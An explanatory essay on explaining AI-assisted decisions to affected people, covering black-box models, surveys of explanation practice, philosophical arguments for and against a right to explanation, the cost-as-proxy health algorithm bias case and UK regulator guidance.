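# Explaining AI Decisions to the People They Affect

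## What is being explained, and to whom?

Banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. People who receive an unfavourable decision often want to know why, and the answer can be hard to give, sometimes even for the organisation that made the decision. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods for producing these explanations. Lawyers study the subject because some laws require an explanation, philosophers because they disagree about whether organisations owe people one, and psychologists because people can read an accurate explanation and still not understand the decision.

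The provider of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. A bank may be both, or it may buy its system from a software company. The affected person is the person the decision is about, who may never use or even see the system.

### From facts to a score to a decision

Such a system is built around a model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case (the inputs) and returns an output, usually a number. In lending, the inputs might be income, debts and payment history, and the output a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. Engineers usually create the model by running a training program on thousands of past cases whose outcomes the bank already knows, rather than writing its rules by hand. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fit those outcomes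 about as closely as they can.

A score decides nothing by itself. Someone at the bank picks a threshold, and applicants above it get the loan.

Take an invented bank whose model fits on one line:

Score = 50 + income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the pass mark is 60. A hypothetical applicant earns 30,000 euros, owes 8,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 50 + 30 − 16 − 10 = 54, so the bank refuses her. She knows only what she put on the form and that she was refused. The clerk knows no more, because the screen shows only the inputs and the outcome. The same model would have got her the loan if the pass mark had been 50, so she was refused partly because someone at the bank chose 60.

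A real model of the kind people argue about would have no such short formula. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England report on a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of all reported uses. A gradient-boosting model adds up the results of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions that corrects the errors of the trees before it. In such a model, an extra thousand euros of income can matter a great deal for one applicant and not at all for the next, depending on the rest of the file.

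### Why nobody can see inside

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. People usually cite complexity as the first cause. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI*, points out that developers choose a model's design and the setting in which it learns, but typically do not determine its parameters or how it reaches an answer. An engineer may be able to see every parameter and still be unable to explain the result.

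Secrecy can make even the simplest model a black box. The invented bank's formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, and the applicant could check it by hand. It is a black box to her only because the bank keeps it secret. Companies have reasons for such secrecy. Newman notes that explanations can help competitors copy a model and can let outsiders infer things about the people in the training data.

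A deployer such as a bank may also understand too little about its AI system to explain it to its clerks or customers. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology they had, mainly because they had bought models from others, while 34% reported a complete understanding. The next round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), had similar results. About a hundred firms completed it, and according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these bought-in systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. Both surveys rely on firms' descriptions of themselves, which if anything probably overstate their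 understanding.

Whether an explanation is intelligible also depends on the reader. If a bank published all its code, most users would get no intelligible explanation from it, as Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. The same file can be clear to a data scientist but incomprehensible to the person whose loan application it decided.

### The audiences

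Engineers want explanations that help them find faults in a model. One data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues about a model with 60 inputs that might work equally well with five, and hoped explanation methods would help identify which inputs mattered. Regulators and a bank's own auditors want grounds for approving or stopping a model. They may check whether a tiny change in the inputs causes a large change in the output, which suggests the model is unstable. Staff who act on the output, such as loan officers, need to judge when to overrule it.

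The affected person has other questions, such as whether the refusal was right, whether she can do anything about it, and whom to ask. Newman writes that a developer might use dashboards that plot a model's behaviour in hypothetical situations, while someone with a credit score may only need to know which factor, such as a late payment, lowered it.

Much of the literature refers to the "end user", a term that obscures the difference between people who use an AI system and people affected by its decisions. An end user is someone without technical training who uses an AI system or relies on its output. At the invented bank, that is the clerk, not the applicant, who has never opened the program. Bhatt and colleagues also describe the end user as the person who consumes a model's output or makes decisions based on it, yet they write of "end users affected by the model" as well, and many others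 mix the two meanings in the same way. An explanation that looks fine on the clerk's screen may never reach the applicant.

### Who has received explanations in practice

The best-known evidence on this, now dated, comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so, from about twenty companies and non-profits, described the methods their organisations had deployed. The most common method was feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to one output. The most common recipients were the engineers who had built the model and wanted to check it before launch. The paper summarises eight deployed uses, none of which gave explanations to applicants, patients or policyholders. Engineers received the explanations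 in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

One company in the study helped lenders explain their credit-risk models. Risk analysts reviewed the attributions before launch to check whether the model relied on the same facts a person would, and customer-support staff could use them to tell people what had gone into a decision. The company did not show the attributions to customers directly, though it hoped to one day. An insurance firm wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced their premium. The computation took too long, and when the firm ran it anyway, it mostly found outliers that had influenced every customer's premium but were not similar to any of them.

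Other obstacles were less technical. Explanations often clashed with the judgement of experts in the field, sometimes because the model had relied on a coincidence in the data, and organisations did not want to show those explanations to the public. Some worried about privacy, and many had never decided what the explanation was for. The sample is small, but most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit set up to work out good practice. They would probably be keener than average to inform the public, which makes the result more telling. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which came out of a workshop held with the same non-profit, started from the gap.

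The methods have since spread. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI used some explanation method, and over half used three or more. That figure counts a firm whether it shows the results to its customers or only to its own risk team. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 people who had recently worked with such methods who the explanations were meant for. Respondents could choose more than one audience, and 61.8% chose machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% chose experts in another field and 29.4% chose non-experts. About 44% had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. About seven in ten respondents were academics, so the results reflect research projects more than working deployments.

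Interviews inside companies suggest that explaining things to outsiders is still a low priority. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product managers at nine news organisations, seven of which personalise what readers see. Explanation was rarely a priority even there, since keeping the service running came first, although some teams had built internal tools to show editors what the recommender was doing. A reader has less at stake in a list of articles than an applicant has in a loan, so news is a weak test of how companies treat explanation. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 studies published up to August 2025 and report that practitioners have begun to involve end users in responsible AI work in general, often with considerable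 friction.

People who are willing to explain a system may still do it badly. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes two experiments in which 194 participants on a graduate course designed explanations for a medical device that used machine learning. Most could use the standard software to produce a technical explanation, but most also produced something that the intended readers, nurses and patients, could not have understood. Giving participants a written policy and enforcing it improved compliance but did little to improve the explanations. The participants were students without special training in explanation, but most real projects have no specialist either.

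### Mechanism, or purpose, logic and risks

When the applicant asks why, the bank could give her two quite different kinds of explanation. One is an explanation of mechanism, which shows her how the model computes its output. At the invented bank, that means the formula. For a gradient-boosting model it would mean the trees, and for a large neural network it would mean millions of parameters and some account of what they do.

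The bank could instead write her a letter explaining that the system estimates whether applicants will repay, counting income in their favour and debts and missed payments against them. The letter could add that the record of missed payments is sometimes wrong, and that an applicant who thinks hers is wrong can ask a member of staff to look at the case again. This would explain the system's purpose (what it is for), its logic (which information counts and how) and its risks (what can go wrong). It would also give her a way to object, without including the formula.

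The two are hard to separate when it comes to the word "logic", which European data protection law also uses when it gives people a right to information about automated decisions. Somebody at the bank has to know that debt counts against an applicant before they can write that it does. If they have the formula, they can see the minus sign. If the model is a black box, they have to vary the inputs and watch the outputs, or fit a simpler approximation to the model, and the result can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Nearly a quarter of the 34 people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of those simply found that the explanations matched what they expected.

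Either kind of explanation can be global, describing how a system behaves in general ("missed payments count heavily against everyone"), or local, describing one decision ("your missed payment lowered your score by ten points"). A bank can publish a global explanation before anyone applies, but it can give a local one only after making a decision. Bhatt and colleagues concentrated on local methods because these are usually the most relevant to end users, and none of the people they interviewed reported a global method in use.

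### Explaining and justifying

Knowing how a decision was made does not settle whether it was acceptable. Newman recalls the students in England whose exam grades came from a simple algorithm that gave weight to their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The students learned how it worked, and protests broke out around the country. They had an explanation but no justification, meaning reasons why a decision, or the use of the system at all, is acceptable.

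Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, divide justification into an epistemic part, whether the model is reliable, and a moral part, which includes whether its use is fair and legitimate. The standard way to establish reliability is to run the model on new cases and count the errors, which does not require looking inside the model. This works if the test is large enough and the people in it resemble the people the model will be used on. If the population shifts, a good test record can quickly become worthless. A model can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Developers cannot measure need for health care directly, so they may train a model to predict health costs, which can be a poor guide to need.

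Ordinary people cannot run such tests, so on Huang and Grote's account experts do the checking, and the public is entitled to an assurance that the checks took place and met a proper standard. Huang and Grote hold that justification concerns the model as a whole and everyone it might be used to judge, though they acknowledge Dishaw's opposing view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision.

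They distinguish justification from two purposes that concern an individual decision, recourse and contestability. Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time. Researchers mostly approach it through counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. Developers and deployers bear the burden of proving that a model is reliable, but the applicant who contests her refusal has to find the error herself, using whatever the bank has told her.

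People disagree about how much someone affected by a decision needs to know about how the model works. Some hold that an explanation that doesn't reveal the model's internal workings is only the deployer's word. A bank can describe its system in good faith and be wrong because nobody there has traced how the model produced its output. On this view, someone who loses a home or a job through an error is entitled to the real cause, and if a model is too complex to yield it, the deployer should use an interpretable one. Others hold that people need to know what the system is for, what it counted and how, what can go wrong and how to object. They argue that a deployer can explain all of this, and support it with tests, without knowing the model's internal workings. They add that nobody examines a human loan officer's brain to explain a decision, and that most applicants could do nothing with a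 full account of the mechanism.

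## Are people owed an explanation of decisions made with AI?

An applicant turned down by a bank may want an explanation, and may be better off with one, even if the bank doesn't owe it to her. If she has a right to an explanation, the bank must give one even when it would rather not or when doing so costs money. Philosophers have defended such a right on several grounds. Each supports a somewhat different kind of explanation, and few support a demand to know how the AI system works internally.

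### Informed self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools and began rating teachers with IMPACT, a complex model that a research company had built and kept secret. The city used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever naming the charge. Her argument for a right has five steps:

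1. People have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives, and does so at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
2. People have an important interest in informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, planning their lives so as to meet them, and getting mistakes put right.
3. Secret or very complex decision-making threatens that interest.
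4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Decision-makers can supply explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh limits the second step to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others. Courts and benefit offices qualify. So do private firms, plausibly including banks, that distribute things people need to do well in life.

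An obvious objection to Vredenburgh's fourth step is that a little evidence may be enough to contest a decision, even without an explanation. She considers a real case. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of service jobs for which he was qualified. Every employer used a personality test, and every one turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, though Behm never got an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position have no lawyer in the family and would not have known that there was anything to complain about. Someone rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one, so she needs the employer's reasons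 in order to object.

The harder problem is giving useful explanations at a reasonable cost. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, most readers won't understand a detailed one, and tailoring one to each reader would be too expensive. In response, Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons for them, general information about what tends to get people the result they want, and access to free experts. Her model for these experts is the caseworker whom welfare claimants in Indiana could call, before the state automated the process, to find out which document or signature was missing.

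A high-level description of how a system works can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. A fruit picker who earned 26,000 dollars between January and June and nothing afterwards would appear to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the months when she was rightly on benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning how the system handled their own files.

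On this argument, the bank's applicant could ask whether missed payments count against her, why the bank thinks they should, and what generally makes someone a better risk, but she would not be entitled to the model's parameters. Vredenburgh would let the bank use an opaque model only if this simpler description is accurate enough to act on. She accepts that for some very complex models it will be a little inaccurate, and she tolerates this more readily when an institution hands out benefits than when it imposes harms or withholds entitlements. If the stakes are high and people have no chance to learn how to comply, she would forbid the opaque procedure altogether.

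### Agency and consideration

Other defenders of the right start from people's ability to make up their own minds. Huang and Grote mention Jongepier and Keymolen among those who connect explanation with agency. These defenders argue that people decide for reasons and plan on the basis of those reasons, and that they need certain knowledge to do either. For example, a patient whose doctor recommends surgery after an AI system has read her scan has to agree, refuse or ask for a second opinion, and she can't weigh the advice without knowing the reasons for it. Lying to her would be wrong partly because she would be consenting to something other than what she believed, and keeping the reasons from her has a similar effect.

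People are not owed every fact that would improve their decisions. They are owed knowledge only if it matters to something central in their lives and somebody has it or is responsible for providing it. News of a closed roundabout on the way to a meeting is too trivial to be owed, and nobody is to blame for people not knowing what physicists have yet to discover.

People who ask "Why?" may want causes or reasons. A diner who orders the vegetarian dish might say that his parents never ate meat, or that he wants to cut emissions. Both answers help explain his choice, but only the second gives what he sees as a reason to choose the dish. A patient who asks why she needs surgery wants a reason of this kind, and a description of a neural network's layers doesn't give her one.

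This argument applies whether or not a machine was involved, since a surgeon who gives no reasons wrongs the patient in the same way. Robbins (2019) likewise holds that the demand for an explanation applies to decisions, not systems, and Vredenburgh applies her own argument to any opaque bureaucracy. On this view, a bank would owe people reasons for refusing them loans whether or not it used AI, but it would not owe anyone an explanation of an AI filter for its junk mail.

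In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant look for something deeper than transparency. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them consideration, and that decision-makers who rely on opaque systems sometimes fail to give it. Some of the duties of consideration are practical and others are evidential. The evidential duties concern accuracy, available evidence that was ignored, and evidence that it would be morally wrong to use.

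Suppose the applicant explains on the form that she missed her payment because another bank had frozen her account by mistake. If the model has no input for such remarks, her explanation won't affect the score. A clerk can notice the omission and correct for it only if they know what the model takes into account. Of all the arguments for a right to an explanation, this one comes closest to requiring knowledge of the mechanism, because somebody at the bank has to know what the model counts before anyone can say that the bank considered her case. Even so, a list of the inputs and a fair idea of their weight would often be enough.

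### Power and the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) thinks organisations owe explanations mainly to the public and only secondarily to the people they turn down. He argues that good results alone do not justify power over other people. Those who govern must also be entitled to their power and use it in the right way, under known limits and rules. In a democracy, citizens give them that entitlement and can withdraw it. Citizens can do neither sensibly unless they can tell how the power is being used and by whom. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement, and he argues that those in power can meet it only if they can explain their decisions.

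Lazar illustrates the point with a town that selects a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, she cannot tell whether he is a constable or a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

On Lazar's account, an adequate explanation lets a reasonably competent citizen judge whether an organisation is using its power legitimately. The organisation has to be able to explain its decisions when asked, but need not send an explanation with every one. It should be able to say which rules and data it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made the choices and on whose authority. Lazar says explicitly that a technical account of how the model operates is not essential. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026)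 takes up his argument and agrees that legitimacy does not require anyone to be able to dissect every output, so long as ordinary people can understand the framework that governs the system.

The applicant gets less from this than she might expect, because Lazar allows an organisation to explain itself to the public's representatives instead of the public if publishing the rules would let people game them. That is reasonable for the armed forces, his example, but in lending it could leave a parliamentary committee well informed about a bank's model while the applicant knew nothing. She is helped more by another of Lazar's conditions for legitimate power, that someone who faces an adverse decision can see the evidence and reasons behind it and answer them. There is also some doubt about whether a bank governs anyone. Lazar has a strong case that platforms govern when they decide what people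 may say online, but the case is less clear for one lender among many.

### Doubts about the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be good because they would make decisions more transparent, help people check them for fairness, let people direct their own lives, and reveal wider social harm. She argues that to do these things, an explanation would have to identify factors without which the decision would have been different, at a level of detail that suits the person asking.

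Her example is a mortgage applicant who learns that a short loan history counted against her. The applicant now knows what to change, but not whether the bank was fair. To judge that, she needs to know whether a long loan history counts because it shows responsible borrowing or merely because it tends to go with being well off.

Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanations of decisions made with AI. For complex models, it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably find the factors that made the difference. Automated systems also have no reasons of their own to give. Finally, a right has to be worth the burden it imposes, and this one would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, she argues, that is reason enough to act, regardless of how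 the system works.

The model's lack of reasons is a weaker objection to a right to explanation than it seems, because the bank had reasons for using loan histories and for setting the pass mark where it did. Vredenburgh wants the bank to give those reasons. Taylor grants that a system might have reasons by proxy, but replies that companies usually hide these too. However, a right to explanation is largely meant to end that secrecy.

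Outcomes also have a limit, because they show patterns across many people and can miss a mistake in one person's case. A bank that treats every group fairly could still refuse a woman a loan because someone typed in her debts wrongly. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve each of the purposes she lists. Her doubt about complex models is the only one that defenders of a right to an explanation can't answer by argument alone.

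Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. They reject a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, and a right to a higher-level explanation, which is close to what Vredenburgh proposes. They also reject a right based on public reason, roughly the idea that those in power must justify their rules in terms every citizen could reasonably accept. *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), a notice from MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, outlines their argument that explanations are sometimes important but that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

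According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo object that reading an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and that nobody can assume laypeople have both. Vredenburgh's free experts would meet some of this objection, provided that someone pays for them. Experiments are needed to find out how much people understand.

### Accuracy instead of explanation

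In 2019, Alex London asked, with medicine in mind, why anyone needs to know how a system reached its answer if the system demonstrably works. In Taylor's summary of his argument, doctors already follow many recommendations that rest on strong evidence but that nobody can explain well, so it would be misguided to demand an explanation of every automated one. Lazar restates the argument as a choice between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that has proved to work better for reasons nobody knows, in which a sensible patient would take the second.

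Lazar thinks this case is persuasive because of features of medicine that many other fields lack. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials. Patients in a well-run health system have grounds to trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. But when a judge denies bail on a model's advice, nobody will ever find out whether the defendant would have offended if released.

Lending resembles bail more than medicine. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, unless it experiments by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. Its interests also differ from the applicant's. It may be better off turning away a good customer if checking her file would cost more than her loan would earn.

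London's argument also allows for more explanation than it first seems to. The patient who takes the better treatment does not know how it works, but her doctor can still tell her what it is for, how patients did in the trials and what the side effects are. She needs all of that to decide, but she does not need to know the mechanism. His argument therefore counts against a duty to explain how a treatment or a model works inside, but not against a duty to provide the other information.

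### Are people held to a lower standard?

Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant a loan. At one, a loan officer reads her file and talks to her for ten minutes. At the other, a gradient-boosting model scores the file. When she asks both banks why, the officer says that her missed payment worried him. The other bank runs a feature attribution method and tells her that the missed payment lowered her score more than any other factor.

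Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that many people would overrate the officer's answer by regarding it as the real explanation and the bank's as a poor substitute. The officer has given a reason, but he couldn't describe the process in his brain that led to the refusal. Perhaps he disliked her clothes in the first few seconds and now sincerely believes he refused her because of the payment. Judges can do something similar when they settle on the outcome that seems fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Young (2022) reports that psychologists have a related explanation for the public's unease about algorithms, which is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

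Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation of some kind, but they object to demanding a model's inner workings when a human decision-maker need only give reasons. They write that we can explain a thing's behaviour through physics, through design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims. People explain one another in the last of these ways, and Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same type of explanation for algorithms. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 opposed using AI in decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could produce a full and satisfactory explanation. They fear such a rule would keep the best tools out of the fields that could gain most from them.

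Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.

The example of the two banks supports the first premise. Both cited the missed payment, and either could be wrong about what decided the outcome. The model is easier to examine in one respect, because the bank using it can delete the missed payment, run the file again and see whether the score clears the pass mark. Nobody can run that test on the officer, because the officer will remember the applicant.

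Critics of the second premise start from that advantage. Günther and Kasirzadeh, as Taylor notes, would hold automated systems to a higher standard of transparency than people. If transparency is worth having, and a model can easily provide more of it, that is a reason to ask for more. Engineers also choose how a model works and can change it, so they are responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for the officer's brain.

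Some faults come to light only when someone examines the design. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, the software that controlled the angle of the aircraft relied heavily on a single sensor. The sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing is a fine explanation of the kind we give for people's actions, but it would not help anyone prevent the next crash. Something similar could happen with a loan. A loan officer who saw an empty income box would probably ask the applicant what she earned, but software might read it as zero. "Your income was too low" would then correctly describe what the model acted on, and only someone who checked how the data gets in would find the error.

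In other cases, it may be impossible to honestly describe a model's workings as reasons. A neural network that recognises dogs combines pixel values into intermediate quantities, one of which might be the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. If the result depends on quantities like that, which match no human concept, an explanation in terms of beliefs about legs and ears would be made up.

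Hill offers another argument against the second premise. Human brains evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people have a fair idea of how other people go wrong. AI systems differ a great deal, change fast, and may go wrong in ways nobody has seen, including new and better hidden forms of discrimination. His short paper gives no real case of such a new form, so this is more a worry than a finding. But even a familiar prejudice can affect more people when a model learns it. A bank officer with a prejudice against one neighbourhood harms the people who come to his desk, and a colleague may notice, while a model that has learned the same pattern applies it to everyone the bank scores.

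Whether the standards should differ depends on who is asking. The applicant can use a reason from either bank, so Zerilli and colleagues seem to be right that one standard is enough for what she is told. For the bank's own checks, the better argument is for holding the model to a stricter standard, since the tests are cheap and a single fault can affect thousands of people. Lazar adds that human officials have never had to reveal the workings of their minds to explain their decisions. They can say which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike, and an organisation that uses a model can give the same information.

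### The premise that divides them

The two camps disagree less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. The defenders mostly ask for rules and reasons, and none of the philosophers discussed here wants banks to send applicants a list of parameters. Taylor would give up on explanations for opaque systems, but she still wants some way to hold the people who run them accountable, and she grants that people have the interests Vredenburgh wants to protect.

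Vredenburgh and Taylor disagree about an assumption in her fifth step. She assumes that a decision-maker with a complex model can describe its rules simply, and accurately enough for people to act on, without spending too much. She cites existing techniques for approximating a complex model with a simpler one, and areas of law that already require human decision-makers to explain themselves. Taylor doubts that anyone can reliably get such descriptions out of the most complex models. Who is right depends on how much people can learn about a model from the outside. If Vredenburgh is right, the strongest objection to a right to explanation fails. If Taylor is right, a bank that uses a black-box model can offer a refused applicant little more than statistics about how it treats people in general, and those who think she deserves more will have to ask the bank to use a simpler model.

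## What can be explained without opening the black box?

A bank can explain a good deal about a refusal without knowing how its model computed the score, because people decided what the system was for, what it should predict, which facts to feed it and where to set the pass mark. The bank can find out other things, such as how often the model is wrong, by comparing its outputs with what later happened. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure, since outsiders can scrutinise a system if they know its objectives or training data.

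### What the bank knows about its own system

The bank can start by explaining the system's purpose, which may be to estimate who will repay or to find the most profitable customers. Someone who repays early is a safe borrower but pays little interest, so the choice of purpose can determine whether she gets a loan.

The bank can also state exactly what the model predicts, which engineers call the target. "Repayment" is too vague, because training requires a yes or no for every past loan. The bank might count a loan as repaid if the borrower never fell more than 90 days behind in the first two years. By that definition, the loan of a borrower who lost her job in that period, fell four months behind and then repaid in full counts as not repaid.

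The bank can list the data it uses and explain where each item comes from and why it is relevant. If its records of missed payments come from a credit register, applicants can check the register for mistakes. They can also see from the list what the bank ignores, such as the reason for a missed payment.

The bank can explain whether the score alone determines the decision or a loan officer may overrule it. If officers overrule it only once in a thousand cases, the bank should publish that too, because in practice the score determines the outcome. The bank can also publish the pass mark and its reasons for choosing it. A lower mark would mean more loans, but also more unpaid loans.

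Describing a model's accuracy takes more than one number. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past loans that it kept out of the training data. Of these borrowers, 900 repaid and 100 did not. The model gives a passing score to 810 of the 900 and to 30 of the 100. It is right about 880 people, or 88%, but it would have refused 10% of those who repaid and accepted 30% of those who did not. The bank can calculate both error rates separately for women and men, or for older and younger people. However, the test can't cover the people the bank refused.

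The bank can warn people about known risks, such as errors in the credit register or training data that predates a recession. It can also tell them who is responsible for the system, including any outside supplier, and explain whom to write to if they object, by when, and what the reviewer has the power to change.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A vague description of a system's target can hide a serious fault. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes programmes in which American health systems give patients with complex needs specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems were then applying such tools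 to roughly 200 million people a year.

The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. If the score measured need fairly, Black and White patients with the same score should have been equally ill on average. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

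The disparity arose because the designers had trained the model to predict what a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. In the hospital's data, Black patients had on average 58% more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without the disparity, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

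The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted illness. This reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

The fault was in the choice of target, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have had it, and nobody had to trace the model's internal computation to find it. The manufacturer could have disclosed the target in one sentence: "The score estimates how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year." Any doctor or patients' group could then have asked whether spending is a fair measure of need. They would have had no reason to ask if the manufacturer had written "The score identifies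 patients with complex health needs," which describes what the designers hoped for. Researchers would still have needed the medical records to measure the harm caused by the choice of target.

### Publishing the design

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) argues that providers should routinely publish and defend choices like this one. It compares explaining an algorithm to explaining a chair. People can understand why a chair has a flat seat and four legs without knowing any physics, once they know that its maker wanted it to be comfortable and stable. Similarly, a provider can explain what it built a system to achieve, how it turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system does by that measure. The paper calls these value, translation and performance transparency.

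The main example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the gates. They want to keep terrorists out without discriminating or causing too much disruption. The vendor explains that the system compares every face with a database of terrorists' photographs, and that it treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. The vendor defines fairness as equal error rates across races and genders. It also publishes the measured error rates and the conditions in which the system performs badly, such as poor light.

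Each of these statements gives critics something specific to challenge. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object that missing a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. Some arithmetic supports them. If one spectator in 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in is right 99.998% of the time, so a vendor who aims only for overall accuracy could end up selling a system that stops no one. People can work this out from the stated goal without knowing how the system compares faces.

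Loi and colleagues also call for consistency transparency, which requires deployers to prove that they apply the same model to everyone. They cite work by Kroll and colleagues suggesting that a deployer could prove this even for a black box. If engineers retrain the model, the same applicant might pass in May and fail in June, so the deployer should announce and justify the change.

Loi and colleagues argue that someone who accepts all this still has no claim to an exception. They imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving resource by lottery. If the person in charge skips the lottery for the head physician's son, he wrongs everyone else, and if he skips it for everyone who asks, there is no lottery left. They borrow from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions. They conclude that if a system serves justifiable goals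 well enough and its deployer uses it consistently, every decision it produces is justified, even when the prediction was wrong.

This is persuasive for errors that nobody could have avoided at a reasonable cost, such as turning down a good borrower whose file looks like those of people who failed to repay. But consistency does not justify a decision if the bank applied its rule to a false record. Courts apply the law consistently, yet people can appeal when a court gets the facts wrong. Loi and colleagues intend design publicity for the public, or for a regulator acting on its behalf, and do not offer it as a replacement for explanations of individual decisions.

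Providers can already publish much of this information in model cards and system cards. Huang and Grote describe a model card as a short document that accompanies a model and sets out its performance and the value judgments behind its design and testing. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and developers of large language models often publish one with a new release. But a software company's model card could not include the pass mark for the loan applicant, because the bank chose it later, so she also needs an explanation from the bank.

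### Six types of explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, and the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science, published guidance in 2020 for organisations in the bank's position. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* distinguishes six types of explanation. Each has a process side, about how the organisation designed and runs the system, and an outcome side, about a particular decision. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the part that sets out the types, would ask roughly the following of the bank:

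| Type | Process | Outcome for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the bank chose a model it could explain, and how it obtains reasons from it | Why the bank refused her, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who built, supplied and runs the system | Whom to ask for a human review, how long it takes and what the reviewer will consider |
| Data | Where the training data came from and how the bank checked it | Which facts about her the bank used, and their sources |
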